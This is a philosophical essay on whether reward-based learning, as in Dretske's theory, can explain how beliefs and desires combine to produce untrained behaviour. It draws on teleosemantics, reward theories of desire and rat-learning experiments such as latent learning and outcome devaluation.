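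Dretske treats a pure desire as the tendency for a result to strengthen links, which makes such sequences harder to explain. Saturday's beer can't strengthen anything before Saturday, so it can't have built the links behind what she does on Wednesday. Earlier beers could have built links, but only to going to the fridge. Dretske might say that her wish to have beer left on Saturday isn't a pure desire, because it depends on what she believes about her housemate and the weekend. That is plausible, but such a desire already works in combination with beliefs, so it can't explain where the ability to combine desires with beliefs comes from.

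### New behaviour from old meanings

Dretske referred Melnyk to a chapter on how reasons interact. Applied to novel behaviour, the idea is that states which acquired their meanings in earlier learning can combine to produce behaviour that none of them has produced before.

In the woman's case, one state came to mean that there is beer in the fridge, because it indicated beer on the evenings when she went there and found some. Another came to mean that something is locked, through years of experience with bicycles, lockers and diaries. A third came to mean that her housemate is at home. Each state has its own history of reward, which could fit Dretske's account. Tonight they occur together with her wish to have beer on Saturday, and they cause her to hide the key. Reward has never linked any of them to hiding a fridge key, but Dretske can still say that she hid it because of what they represent.

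This reply avoids Ludwig's objection about the order of events, because the woman's states had their meanings before they caused her to hide the key. So untrained behaviour may be a better place than trained behaviour to look for an effect of meaning.

But this depends on what the earlier learning left behind. On the simple account of recruitment, it left a link from an indicator to a movement, and two such links don't combine to produce a new movement. Suppose a rat has learned to press a bar for food when a light is on and to pull a chain for water when a tone sounds. If the experimenter presents the light and the tone together, the two links compete. The rat will probably press the bar if it is more hungry than thirsty, and pull the chain if it is more thirsty. Its states and desires interact here, and one could call the result a choice, but only between two trained movements. To produce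 a third movement, the rat would need to have stored something that its other states could use, such as the information that pressing the bar brings food.

This makes it more important to know what C represents, which Stich left open. If C represents only the light, it contains nothing about what pressing leads to, so it is little help in working out a new action. If C represents that pressing will produce food, it is just the kind of entry that the combining agent stores. A rat with that belief might not press the bar when food in the tray would attract a larger rat.

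Even the more useful meaning would not be enough. C could have the function of indicating that pressing will bring food and still be connected only to the pressing movement. We would describe its meaning with separate words for pressing and for food, but the state itself might have no separate parts for other states to use. The woman can connect her belief about the fridge with her belief about what her housemate drinks because they share the concept of beer. Recruiting an indicator for one movement doesn't explain how a learner acquires a concept that can occur in both beliefs.

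Ludwig suggests a repair on Dretske's behalf, in which training recruits C for a role instead of a movement, so that C causes different behaviours depending on which other states are present. Citing the woman's belief would then explain why she is organised so that the belief, together with those other beliefs and that desire, makes her hide the key. This describes what beliefs do much better, but Ludwig doubts that reward could recruit a state for such a role.

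His reason is that a reward affects the learner only through stimuli to its body, such as the taste of beer. These stimuli act as rewards regardless of what the learner's inner states indicate. But the role C needs to acquire depends on what C indicates in the world and on what the learner's other states represent. It is hard to see how the taste of beer could determine how a belief about the fridge should combine with a belief about a housemate.

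Ludwig presents this as a puzzle and doesn't claim to prove that reward can't do it. The puzzle is hardest if we imagine one kind of reward for one movement. If the learner were rewarded for many actions in many circumstances, training might favour states that worked well in combination, even though no single reward specified how to combine them. That would still be learning from reward, but by a different process from the one that connected the rat's state to the bar.

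### What built the combining mechanism?

Even if states with old meanings do combine, something has to combine them in a way that suits those meanings. The woman's beliefs and her wish lead her to hide the key, but a worse mechanism might have led her to water the plants.

Ludwig notes that giving someone's reasons both explains why the behaviour occurred and shows what could be said for it from the agent's point of view. Reward can explain why the two go together in the trained rat. Pressing in the light makes sense for a hungry rat because it brings food, and the rat presses because doing so has brought food before. But hiding the key had never brought the woman anything. If she still does what her beliefs and desires make sensible, the combining mechanism must be responsible.

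Reward couldn't have built this procedure for combining beliefs and desires by recruitment in Dretske's sense, because the procedure doesn't indicate any particular condition in the world and has no particular movement to control. Reward might still have strengthened the procedure in another way, by reinforcing it whenever acting on a combination of beliefs turned out well.

However, reward can only strengthen what already happens. Just as the rat first had to press the bar by luck, a child would have to combine beliefs at least clumsily before reward could make her better at it. Luck alone would not be enough. If the imaginary agent picks one of its 30 actions at random, and only one is suitable, it has a one-in-30 chance of choosing correctly. A reward for the lucky choice could strengthen the link for that combination of two beliefs and a desire, but there are 1,899 other combinations.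 To benefit from the reward in those cases too, the agent would already need a way to apply what it had learned about one combination to the rest.

Evolution is another candidate. People may inherit much of their ability to combine beliefs, as they inherit their eyes. They don't inherit beliefs about particular fridges, but an evolutionary account may be able to explain how such beliefs get their functions. Millikan (2021), in *A Bet With Peacocke*, holds that evolution can give a function even to something that has never existed before and that only one individual has. For example, a person's immune system can make an antibody that no body has made before, against a new virus. The antibody still has the function of binding to that virus, because it comes from a system that evolved to make things that bind to invaders. Evolved mechanisms for learning and forming concepts might similarly give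 a new belief a function in guiding behaviour.

But this answer would reduce what learning from reward explains. In the rat, reward was supposed to explain both what C represents and why C causes pressing. If evolution built the woman's combining mechanism, reward might explain what her states represent, but it would only partly explain why they lead her to hide the key. Dretske could accept this, since the idea of a structuring cause allows for more than one. He would then need to explain how reward and natural selection fit together, because selection favoured the mechanism long before this woman's states had any meaning.

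### Does the old meaning explain the new behaviour?

In a 1989 essay that Bij de Weg quotes, Dretske says we can reject "at the outset" any theory of meaning on which having a meaning isn't causally relevant. *Explaining Behavior* gives an example of the irrelevance he wanted to avoid. A soprano singing a plea may shatter a glass with her high notes, but the glass would have broken even if the sounds had meant nothing.

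The combining mechanism might respond to the woman's states as the glass responds to the notes. A second woman could now have a physically identical brain but have learned about beer in a town where every bottle contained an alcohol-free copy with the same taste. On Dretske's account, the two women's states could differ in meaning because they indicated different things during learning. But the mechanism responds to the same physical states in both women, so both hide the key, and the difference in meaning doesn't affect what they do.

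Dretske could accept all of this, because he claimed that meaning explains why a state has the effects it has, not that meaning triggers movements. We can test his claim by supposing that the first woman's state had indicated milk instead while she was learning. It would have come to work together with her wish for milk and her thoughts about breakfast, and tonight it would not have led her to hide the key from a housemate who drinks only beer. So what the state indicated in the past does seem to help explain the new behaviour.

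This defence works only if the earlier learning gave the state those connections to her other thoughts. If learning had only linked the state to walking to the fridge, she would have acquired the same link whether her history was with milk or with beer, so the difference between those histories could not have affected what she did with the key. Like the defence of Dretske in the rat's case, this one also supports a role only for what the state indicated, not for the meaning it acquired.

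One could try to bring meaning closer to the mechanism by tying it to the physical states themselves. The philosopher Paul Noordhof proposed that a state's content, or what it represents, depends partly on its intrinsic properties, those it has regardless of its history or surroundings. A mechanism that responded to those properties might then respond partly to content. Dretske discussed this proposal in the same 1996 reply in which he answered Melnyk. He admitted one of the faults Noordhof had found in his account and said he had known about it when he wrote the book, but he denied that Noordhof's theory better explained what content does.

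Ludwig would explain behaviour without appealing to the past at all. His computer doesn't sink through his desk, and one can explain this by saying that the desk is solid or by citing the electrostatic forces where the two surfaces meet. These explanations don't compete, because the microscopic structure that accounts for the forces also explains why the desk is solid. Ludwig thinks that reasons and brain processes may be related in a similar way. If so, a belief could explain an action the agent has never performed before as well as it explains a habit, because the explanation doesn't depend on past rewards.

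Ludwig admits that philosophers still have to work out what sort of grounding in the brain would make reasons more than idle by-products, and whether reasons plausibly have it. His proposal also answers only the explanatory question. Even if the woman's belief explains why she hid the key, as solidity explains why the computer stays put, we would still need to know how she came to have a brain in which that belief could lead her to hide the key.

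## Do other theories of representation and desire give a better answer?

In Dretske's account, rewarding a movement both gives an inner state its meaning and connects that state to behaviour. He therefore has to explain both how a belief with no history of reward gets its meaning and how it guides behaviour. Millikan traces meaning to evolution instead.

### How can a new belief have a function?

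Millikan's theory is a form of teleosemantics, which explains what a state represents by its biological function, and explains functions by selection, usually natural selection. On her theory, one mechanism produces an inner representation and another uses it, and natural selection shaped the two to work together. The representation's content, or what it represents, is the condition that must hold for the mechanism that uses it to succeed in the way that explains its past successes.

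For example, a honeybee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and the form of the dance varies with where the nectar is. Other bees respond by flying to the corresponding place. The dance represents nectar at that place, because the presence of nectar there explains why bees that followed dances usually found some. Millikan points out that bees could follow a wrong dance and find nectar by luck, say because a strong wind blew them off course. Such accidents don't affect what dances represent, since they don't explain most past successes.

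Suppose the nectar is in a garden planted last month. No earlier dance had the function of sending bees to that garden, but Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, defends Millikan's explanation of how today's dance can have it. The mechanism that produces the bee's dance has a relational function, which is to produce a dance that corresponds to wherever the nectar is. By doing so, it also sends other bees to the nectar and brings nectar in. If today's nectar is to the south-east, the dance itself acquires the functions of sending bees south-east and bringing in nectar, which Roloff calls derived functions. An item has a derived function F2 if the mechanism that made it has functions F1 and F2, performs F2 by first performing F1, and made the item in roughly the way it normally performs F1. Here F1 is producing a dance that matches the nectar's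 location, and F2 is sending bees there.

Roloff thinks people plausibly have mechanisms whose function is to form a concept of whatever they have just come across. The woman's concept of beer would then have the derived function of collecting and storing information about beer. If she read a note on the door a minute ago and now believes there is beer in the fridge, her belief can already have content, even though it has never led to a reward or to any behaviour. This is a clear advantage over Dretske's account.

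Millikan's theory also gives a partial answer to the explanatory question. Our ancestors' beliefs often corresponded to the world, which helped preserve the mechanisms that use beliefs. So facts about representation help explain why people have minds in which beliefs can combine to guide an action. But this explanation applies only to human beliefs in general, because the mechanisms evolved long before the woman had her belief about beer.

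Millikan leaves most of the causal question to psychology. She says we don't yet know much about how people normally develop concepts, or even whether children learn to have beliefs about the past or develop that ability without learning it.

The philosopher Justin Garson, whom Roloff quotes, objects that derived functions can't explain much beyond cases like the bee's dance. A bee can vary only a few features of its dance, such as its angle and speed, and Garson says this will get it "not as far as flatbed auto-feed scanners or communism". He also finds it inelegant to deny that new items have functions and then grant them functions of a second kind. Roloff replies that anything with a relational function automatically has derived functions, so they are not an extra device. The bee's dance is limited because its relational function is limited, while the function of forming concepts may cover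 almost anything a person meets.

This is a good reply about functions, but it makes the causal question more pressing. Millikan holds that a mechanism can't have a function unless its ancestors had some effective way of performing it. To say that people have a mechanism for forming concepts of almost anything, we have to suppose that they can already form such concepts and use them in new beliefs, and how they do that is a large part of what we wanted to know.

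### Is learning a kind of selection?

The philosopher David Papineau proposed a more direct way for new beliefs to have functions. If learning is a selection process, like natural selection but within one lifetime, then learned states can have functions of their own. Kingsbury (2008), in *Learning and Selection*, tests whether learning fits a definition of selection as repeated cycles of variation and copying, in which interaction with the environment causes some items to be copied more than others. Copying matters because sorting alone doesn't create functions. Waves grind soft rocks into sand sooner than hard ones, but the surviving rocks aren't hard in order to withstand the waves.

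Operant conditioning may well pass Kingsbury's test. A pigeon scratches the floor, pecks a button and does other things, and the pecking multiplies because it brings food. Human trial and error is harder to fit to the test. In one of Kingsbury's examples, a gardener spends years testing hypotheses about how to grow good tomatoes by changing the soil's acidity, the nutrients and the variety. Each promising hypothesis leads to a modified version, like a parent producing offspring. But when the gardener finds the right one, it becomes a belief and stops producing new versions, so it has survived without reproducing. Kingsbury leaves open the possibility that each recall of the belief counts as a new copy.

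Many beliefs don't come from trial and error. Someone who reads that Paris is the capital of France usually believes it without first trying out other beliefs about the capital. The woman gets her belief from the note on her door in the same way, so selection among her beliefs can't explain how that belief got its content.

Garson and Papineau respond in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents* that functions don't require copying. They think an item can gain a function just by persisting longer than others in its population because of what it does. They imagine a rat that finds edible red things and inedible blue things. One neuron responds to red and another to blue, and each connects to a third neuron that triggers feeding. The red connection brings food and survives, and the blue one disappears. On their view, the red connection now has the function of causing feeding, because causing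 feeding preserved it. They say most teleosemanticists would take its activity to represent that something edible is present, though Karen Neander would say it represents something red.

Rocks on a beach seem to be a counterexample, since hard rocks also last longer than soft ones. The best answer is probably that the rocks don't form a population in the right sense. One rock's hardness normally makes no difference to how long its neighbour lasts, whereas the two connections compete to control the same neuron.

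Even if Garson and Papineau are right about functions, their rat example has the same limitation as Dretske's. The red connection survived because it caused feeding, and nothing in its history prepared it to help produce an action such as hiding food. A belief also can't simply inherit a function from the concepts in it. Kingsbury compares this to a can-opener accidentally assembled from parts of other devices. Its handle is for turning a cog and its blade is for cutting, but the device as a whole has no function, even if it opens cans.

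Kingsbury suggests that teleosemanticists could give up functions for beliefs and keep them for concepts. A belief would then get its content from its concepts, much as a sentence gets its meaning from its words. This fits the beer case well, because a belief the woman formed a minute ago would need no history of its own. However, infants form many concepts before they can do much that anyone could reward. Kingsbury speculates that forming concepts may be rewarding in itself, but knows of no research that settles this.

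### States tied to no single response

The philosopher Kim Sterelny describes the difference between the rat and the woman more directly. His book *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), as summarised by Christensen (2009) in *The decoupled representation theory of the evolution of cognition*, sets out increasingly complex grades of representation. The simplest is detection, and the most complex is decoupled representation, which carries information about the world but isn't tied to any single response. Sterelny considers decoupled representations belief-like. The rat's state C, which only makes it press a bar, is at or near the simple end, and the woman's belief is decoupled.

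This description seems correct, but saying that the woman's belief is the kind of state that can guide many actions doesn't explain how it came to do so. Similarly, if a caretaker's key opens every door in a building, calling it a master key doesn't explain how it opens them. For that, we would need to know the shape of its teeth and how the locks respond to them.

The definition also covers some states that aren't flexible in the way the woman's belief is. Suppose that when a light is on, a trainer separately rewards a rat for pressing a bar when hungry, pulling a chain when thirsty and climbing a ladder when cold. The rat's state isn't tied to a single response, but reward has strengthened each of its links to a response, which isn't true of the woman's belief.

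Sterelny also describes the selection pressures that led from simple detection to decoupled representation. These pressures may explain why flexible states benefited some animals, but they wouldn't explain how a brain can have such states, or how one person's belief about beer became flexible.

Critics disagree about where the grades of representation fall. According to Walmsley (2022), Christensen argues that Sterelny's most complex system for controlling behaviour evolved as early as the nervous system. If so, many animals would have it, and it would be a poor guide to what is special about belief. Akins and Pollon argue that Sterelny's simplest system leaves much of even the most basic behaviour unexplained. Walmsley defends Sterelny against both criticisms, but a successful defence would show only that Sterelny put animals in the right grades.

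Another possible explanation lies in the system that contains the state. Rupert (2018), in *Representation and mental representation*, builds on Dretske but adds that a state counts as a mental representation only if it belongs to a cognitive system whose parts interact to produce intelligent behaviour. The state's role must also depend on distinctively cognitive processes. One of his examples is a system that has often solved similar problems by applying the same chain of rules, and that then forms a single rule which may apply more flexibly. Experience could leave behind something reusable in this way, but Rupert doesn't claim that this explains how a belief comes to work with almost any desire.

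### Where learning is heading

Teleosemantic theories explain what a state represents in terms of the past. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, explains it in terms of future learning instead. On his view, a state represents whatever property it would most likely become better at indicating in the learner's environment if further learning changed it.

When Buckner's three-year-old daughter saw her first tiger at the zoo, she said "Look at the big kitty!" She had never been able to tell cats from tigers, so nothing in her past discriminations seems to make her state represent cats alone. Buckner thinks it did represent cats, because a child who finds out about her mistake will normally learn to exclude tigers. A reviewer asked why her state couldn't as easily come to represent tigers instead. Buckner replied that in some environments it could, and that the content depends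 on which change is by far the most likely in the child's own environment.

Buckner has in mind learning by prediction. He uses Mark Gluck and Catherine Myers's computer model of the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in learning and memory. The model is a neural network that predicts what information will arrive next from the senses and adjusts its connections to reduce the error in its predictions. Its middle layer has too few units to store every pattern separately, so training merges patterns that predict the same things. Training also pushes apart patterns that predict different things. Buckner compares this second effect to William James's experience with wine. Claret and Burgundy tasted almost identical to James until practice taught him to notice the slight differences between them.

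The theory suggests an experiment to test whether the rat's C represents the light or the food. If the wire to the food dispenser comes loose and the rat simply presses less, we learn little. But if the rat finds another cue for when pressing works, and C starts responding to that cue instead, then C was becoming an indicator of food.

If the rat's learning doesn't revise its states in response to mistaken predictions, Buckner would give C only a simpler kind of content. He thinks it was odd that Dretske concentrated on basic conditioning, since psychologists who study animals rarely describe such conditioning in terms of representation. He treats frogs similarly. They snap at small pellets as readily as at flies, but if they can never learn better, he won't say that they mistake the pellets for flies.

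The merging of patterns may explain some untrained behaviour. Buckner describes an experiment he published in 2016 with Thomas Bugnyar and Stephan Reber. Ravens hide food more quickly and cautiously when another raven is watching. The researchers first taught ravens to look through a peephole to see where an experimenter was hiding food, which the birds could then steal. Later each raven hid its own food in a room with a covered window and one open peephole. The raven could not see any other bird, but a loudspeaker played the sounds of another raven. The ravens behaved as they did when a rival was watching through the open window, and not as they did when the window and peepholes were closed.

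According to Buckner, the ravens learned that seeing food through a peephole and seeing it in the open lead to the same opportunities for theft. They merged their representations of the two situations, so their old precautions against watchers now applied to the peephole too. He takes this to show that the ravens represented seeing, rather than just the direction of another bird's gaze, because there was no gaze to follow. He acknowledges that some sceptics remain unconvinced.

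A similar process might help the woman. If she has learned to hide her chocolate from her housemate and then finds that he takes her beer too, she may merge the two into one category of things he takes. She would then hide the beer without any reward for doing so. But she can't merge them completely, or she would expect beer to melt in the sun, so her representations need to share some parts and keep others separate. The ravens also had an advantage, because they already took precautions when a rival was watching and merging only extended that behaviour to a new situation. Merging alone wouldn't let the woman work out how to protect her beer if she had never needed to protect anything before.

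One objection to a theory that refers to future learning is that the future can't affect behaviour now. Buckner replies that the brain doesn't need to know what its state will eventually indicate. Someone who mistakes a plastic decoy for a duck expects it to quack. When it doesn't, her present expectations and what she hears give her evidence of a mistake. Not every change counts as an improvement, because a bad one will lead to more errors and probably won't last.

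This explains how a learner can detect mistakes without knowing the future, but it gives content only a limited part in explaining what a person does tonight. Dretske's account had trouble with two women whose identical brains had different histories, and Buckner's has the same trouble if their futures differ. Their beliefs could differ in content, but both women would hide the key tonight. The difference would show up only in how they later corrected their mistakes. Buckner mainly defends these contents as a way to predict how animals will respond to evidence of error, and they seem better suited to that than to explaining why the women hide the key.

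### Desire as reward

Most of these theories are about belief, but an action also depends on what the agent wants. Dretske identified a pure desire for something with an animal's tendency to strengthen links when it gets that thing. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder developed a closely related reward theory in their book *In Praise of Desire* (2014). On their view, desiring something consists in the brain's reward system treating it as a reward, meaning that getting it can trigger reinforcement learning. So the hungry rat wants food because getting food can reinforce its bar-pressing.

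*The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) contrasts this view with the common idea that to desire something is to be disposed to bring it about. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he finds, but gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. He has the disposition, but it seems wrong to say that he wants the radios on. The reward theory doesn't imply that he wants this, because the disposition alone doesn't make anything a reward for him.

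Pober describes the reward system as calculating how much reward to expect and how much has arrived. It learns from the difference:

learning signal = reward received − reward expected

If the system expected 2 units and received 5, the signal is +3, and the animal becomes more likely to repeat what it did. If it expected 5 and received 2, the signal is −3, and the animal becomes less likely to repeat what it did. Arpaly and Schroeder connect desire with the reward received, but Pober thinks they should have connected it with the reward expected.

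Pober imagines that Marge, though disgusted by the thought of frog legs, tries them to be polite and loves them. Homer remembers loving a chocolate bar as a child, and his mouth waters as he unwraps one, but he finds it far too sweet. The original theory seems to imply that Marge wanted frog legs all along and that Homer didn't want the chocolate. Arpaly and Schroeder could say that Marge wanted a certain kind of taste and didn't know that frog legs had it. Pober finds it more natural to say that Homer wanted the chocolate and that Marge came to want frog legs by eating them.

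Pober's better argument is that a desire has to move someone to get a thing before she has it, but the reward system registers received reward only when the thing arrives. He illustrates the difference with an experiment by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues, in which monkeys could get apple juice by pressing the correct lever when a light blinked. Early in training, the monkeys' dopamine system produced a burst of activity when the juice arrived. Later the burst came when the light blinked, because the light had raised the expected reward, and the juice was no longer surprising. On Pober's theory, a monkey desires juice if its reward system is set up to respond in this way to signs of juice.

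Arpaly and Schroeder had rejected a view like this, arguing that a prediction can be true or false but a desire can't. Pober replies that a belief and a desire can have the same content and differ in what a person should do with them. If I believe that tomorrow will be sunny and I wake to clouds, I should change my belief. But if I want it to be sunny and I own a weather machine, I should turn it on. A prediction in the reward system could therefore be a desire if it guides action as a desire does. This seems a fair reply, although it makes the definition of desire depend largely on how the rest of the mind uses the prediction.

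Pober's revision helps a little to explain the beer case. The expectation of Saturday's beer can strengthen behaviour on Wednesday, even though the beer itself can't. Once the woman has hidden the key, her expected reward may go up, and the resulting signal could make her more likely to hide things in future. But the signal comes only after she has hidden the key for the first time. And her expected reward goes up only if her reward system can use her belief that hiding the key will protect the beer.

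The original theory has the same gap. Arpaly and Schroeder say that a desire for a means, such as wanting the key hidden, comes from combining a more basic desire with beliefs, but they too assume the ability to combine them. So the reward theory may explain why beer is worth protecting to her, but not how she came up with a way to protect it.

### Desire without reward learning

The philosopher Neil Sinhababu challenged the link between desire and reward learning before Pober revised the theory. In a 2005 blog post, *Is "desire" a natural kind term?*, written as Neil the Ethical Werewolf, he used two imaginary species to criticise the version in Schroeder's earlier book *Three Faces of Desire*.

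Sinhababu imagines a species he calls the Unconditionable. They are born able to do everything that people need reward to learn, and reward never changes how they behave. If they believe an action will bring about something they are after, they do it. They are delighted when they succeed and disappointed when they fail. He thinks they plainly have desires, so learning from reward can't be necessary for desire.

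The other species, the Creatures of Habit, have reward systems like ours but move only in unintentional tics. When a tic happens to come before a reward, it becomes more frequent. But they never do anything because they believe it will bring a reward. Sinhababu thinks they have no desires, so learning from reward can't be sufficient for desire either.

Schroeder could answer by comparing desire to water. Water is water because it is H2O, and a different liquid could be just as clear and drinkable. Similarly, reward learning might be what desire is in human beings, even if other creatures could behave as we do without it. Pober reports that Arpaly and Schroeder do treat the familiar effects of desire as a way to find out what desire is, not as part of its definition. Pober is inclined to define desires as the typical causes of those effects. On his approach, the Unconditionable might have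 desires that work differently from ours, while the reward states of the Creatures of Habit might not count as desires, since they never lead to intentional action.

The two species matter to the wiring problem even if Schroeder is right about the word "desire". The Creatures of Habit behave much as animals would if recruitment were the only way they could learn. Reward strengthens their movements one by one, and they never use what they know to get what they want. The Unconditionable can do this, although reward has taught them nothing. If both species are possible, an animal can have either the ability to learn from reward or the ability to combine beliefs with desires without having the other.

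## What do animal experiments show about learning that goes beyond reward?

Psychologists have long tested whether real animals are like Sinhababu's Creatures of Habit, which learn only when a reward follows a movement. Experimenters let an animal learn something while no reward depends on it, or change how much the animal wants a reward it already knows how to get. Then they watch what the animal does before any new reward can teach it. If its behaviour changes at once and in a suitable way, it has probably learned more than a link between a situation and a movement.

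### Learning a maze without food

In 1930 Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik put three groups of rats through a maze made of a long series of T-junctions. As Blaisdell describes it, one route led from the start box to the goal box, and the other arms were dead ends. Tolman and Honzik counted how many dead ends each rat entered. The first group found food in the goal box every time, and its errors fell steeply. The second group never found any food. The third group found none for ten days, then found food from the eleventh day on.

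On the twelfth day, after a single meal in the goal box, the third group made about as few errors as the rats that had eaten there from the start. If food had to strengthen each correct turn, the third group should have improved gradually, as the first group did. The rats seem to have learned a good deal about the maze when it had no food in it, and to have used what they had learned once food was there. Psychologists call this latent learning.

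Blaisdell points out that the new food may instead have strengthened new links between places and turns in the ordinary way. One run with food would then have had to do what took the first group many runs, which is hard to believe unless the rats already had weak links to the correct turns. They may have had such links, because both unfed groups improved a little during the first ten days. The experimenters took each rat out of the maze when it reached the goal box, which may have been a mild reward. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence that the rats learned the maze without any reward than that rats can know more than their behaviour reveals.

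In a 1949 experiment by Tolman and Henry Gleitman, rats learned to find food at both ends of a T-shaped maze, where one goal box was always lit and the other always dark. The experimenters then shocked the rats' feet in a dark room elsewhere. Back in the maze, the rats preferred the lit box, although they had found food in the dark one and had never been shocked there. The shocks had no doubt made them afraid of the dark, but unless a rat could see the dark box from the junction, it also had to know which arm led there. It would then have combined something it learned in the maze with something it learned in the other room, as Dretske's reply to Melnyk requires.

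### Linking two stimuli without a reward

Sensory preconditioning experiments make it less likely that a hidden reward explains the learning. An experimenter plays a rat two neutral sounds, say a tone and then a clicker, several times without giving it any food. Next the experimenter plays the clicker alone and follows it with food, until the rat goes to the food cup whenever it hears the clicker. When the experimenter then plays the tone alone, the rat goes to the food cup, although food has never followed the tone. *The Dopamine Prediction Error*, a review article, attributes this to a "mental map of relationships between cues" that the animal can update when it learns something new about one of them.

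During the test, the rat may follow two links, from tone to clicker and from clicker to food. Or the clicker may have reminded the rat of the tone when it sounded before food, and the food may have strengthened a link between the remembered tone and food. In that case, the tone already had its own link to food by the time of the test, and reward had helped to build it.

Even this second explanation goes beyond recruitment as Dretske describes it. In his account, training strengthens the effects of an indicator that is present when the reward comes. The second explanation requires the rat's state for the tone to take part in learning while the rat is remembering the tone rather than hearing it.

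### A teaching signal with nothing to reward

Many theorists think that bursts of dopamine, like those in Schultz's monkeys, signal the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. From this single number, an animal could learn that a light has a high value, but not whether juice or bananas will follow it. This kind of learning is called model-free because it adjusts the values of stimuli and actions without recording what leads to what. Model-based learning records what leads to what, so the animal can choose by working out consequences.

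Neuroscientists in Baltimore and Princeton reported in 2017 that dopamine also helps rats learn links between neutral stimuli. They used a virus to make the dopamine neurons of 18 rats sensitive to light, then delivered light through a fibre in the brain. Another 19 rats received the same light through a fibre, but their dopamine neurons did not respond to it.

On the first day, every rat experienced stimulus A 16 times, each time followed by stimulus X. On the second day, the experimenters presented A together with a new stimulus, either C or D, before X, and repeated each combination eight times. Because the rats could already predict X from A, they had little reason to learn about C or D. Psychologists call this effect blocking. For comparison, the rats also received two new stimuli together, E and F, followed by X.

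The experimenters switched on the light for two seconds at the start of X in the trials with C, and two or three minutes after X had ended in the trials with D. Over the next four days, the rats received sugar pellets after X. Then they received C, D and F on their own, without any food.

Both groups went to the food cup often during F and seldom during D, even though D had come before X just as often as F had. So hearing or seeing a stimulus before X wasn't enough to make the rats go to the cup during it later. The control rats went to the cup about as seldom during C as during D. But the rats with light-sensitive neurons went more during C than during D, so the artificial burst had restored the learning that A would otherwise have blocked.

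C seems to have made the rats expect pellets in particular. To test this, the experimenters made five of the light-sensitive rats ill straight after they ate the pellets, and gave another five their pellets about six hours after making them ill. The first five then went to the cup less during C. If C had only acquired a general value, making the pellets unpleasant should not have changed that value. The burst is also unlikely to have simply rewarded the rats for going to the cup, because they hardly went there during the early stages, when the bursts occurred.

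In a second experiment, the researchers used light to silence the dopamine neurons of 17 rats for two and a half seconds during the transition from stimulus B to stimulus Y. The same rats learned that A led to X without the silencing. After X and Y had each been followed by food, these rats spent less time at the food cup during B than during A. The 24 control rats showed no reliable difference.

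The results are impressive but not overwhelming. The test with the unpleasant pellets used only five rats per group. In the first experiment, the difference between the two groups in how they treated C and D was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). The artificial burst also lasted longer than the peak of a natural one, and the light activated whichever neurons both it and the virus reached. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* describes recordings that slightly ease this worry. Dopamine neurons responded naturally to a stimulus that had never come directly before a reward but predicted one through another stimulus. Their activity can therefore reflect such a link, but the recordings don't show that it created the link.

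*Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* describes a later test that measured value separately from links between stimuli. The bursts again produced links, but the researchers found no sign that they had also stored value. This counts against some critics' suspicion that the bursts had taught the rats values and that the apparent links were a side effect, because links and values should then have appeared together.

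This matters for Ludwig's puzzle about how a reward, such as the taste of beer, could prepare a state for the many roles of a belief. The brain may not have to rely on rewards alone. A mechanism that learns from rewards may also learn from other events the animal failed to predict, as in Buckner's account of learning by prediction, and so store information before the animal has any use for it.

### Pressing for food that has lost its appeal

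The experiments with neutral stimuli show that an animal can learn what one event leads to, but to choose an action, it also has to know what its own actions lead to. Stich saw no way to decide whether the trained rat's inner state represented the light or represented that pressing would bring food. Experimenters can find out more by making the food unpleasant after the rat has learned to press, a method called outcome devaluation.

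Adams and Dickinson, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and also gave them another food for free. They then used a mild toxin to put some rats off the earned food and others off the free food. When the rats were later tested with the lever, those put off the earned food pressed less than the others. No food arrived during this test, so the rats could not have learned from it that pressing led to a food they now disliked. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone cannot explain the difference.

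This result is a problem for Thorndike, because a bare link between a situation and a movement contains no information about food. It is less of a problem for Dretske, who says that the inner state C and a desire for the reward used in training together cause the movement, so the pressing should decline if the desire goes. But the rat can apply the right desire to the right movement only if training has left some record of which food the movement brought.

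In 1985, Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla tested whether rats learn which food each action earns. Each rat learned to press a lever and pull a chain. For some, pressing brought a sugar solution and pulling brought food pellets. The experimenters then paired one of the foods with a mild toxin. In the test, the rats performed the action that had earned that food less often and carried on with the other. A general loss of appetite or energy would have reduced both actions.

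Bernard Balleine and Dickinson found the same pattern in 1998 without making the rats ill. Their rats pressed one lever for a salty solution and another for a lemon-flavoured one. After an hour of free access to one of the solutions, they pressed less on the lever that had produced it. The two movements were very similar, so the result is hard to explain by fullness interfering with one kind of movement more than another.

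Training therefore seems to leave the rat with a record of what each action leads to, like the entries of the combining agent. The rat can still use this record when its desires change. The resulting behaviour is untrained in a modest sense, since nobody has ever rewarded the rat for leaving that lever alone. If so, the rat is less simple than it looked in the first account of recruitment. Dretske may welcome this, because it makes the rat more like the woman with the beer. But it also means that strengthening a link from C to a movement doesn't fully explain even a rat pressing a lever.

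The combination has limits. Blaisdell notes that rats usually have to taste the devalued food again before they press less for it. Dickinson and G. R. Dawson found a similar limit in the late 1980s. Switching rats from hunger to thirst made them press more for a sugar solution than for dry pellets only if they had previously had both foods while thirsty. They apparently had to learn from experience how good each food was when they were thirsty. The woman can decide to protect Saturday's beer without having tasted beer on a Saturday, so her desires seem to depend more freely on her other beliefs.

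Long training can also turn an action into what psychologists call a habit, meaning that the action becomes less sensitive to its result. In 1908 Harvey Carr and John Watson found that rats that had thoroughly learned a maze would run into the end wall of a shortened alley. Extended training can also leave a rat pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. Rats tend to remain sensitive to the food's value when it depends on the number of presses, so that faster pressing brings more food. Habits form more easily when food becomes available only after an unpredictable wait, since pressing faster then makes little difference.

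Habits fit recruitment best, since the situation can trigger the movement with little regard for what follows. This is a difficulty for the view that belief originates in recruitment, because more reward for the same action can make the rat's behaviour less like the woman's. Her hundreds of trips to the kitchen may also have formed a habit, if she sometimes finds herself at the fridge before remembering that it is empty.

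### When does an animal act for a goal?

A rat could press a lever less for a devalued food without understanding that pressing produces the food. It might avoid the lever only because the lever reminds it of the food. Psychologists therefore also test whether the animal acts because its action causes the result. For example, they start giving the food for free and see whether the animal stops working for it.

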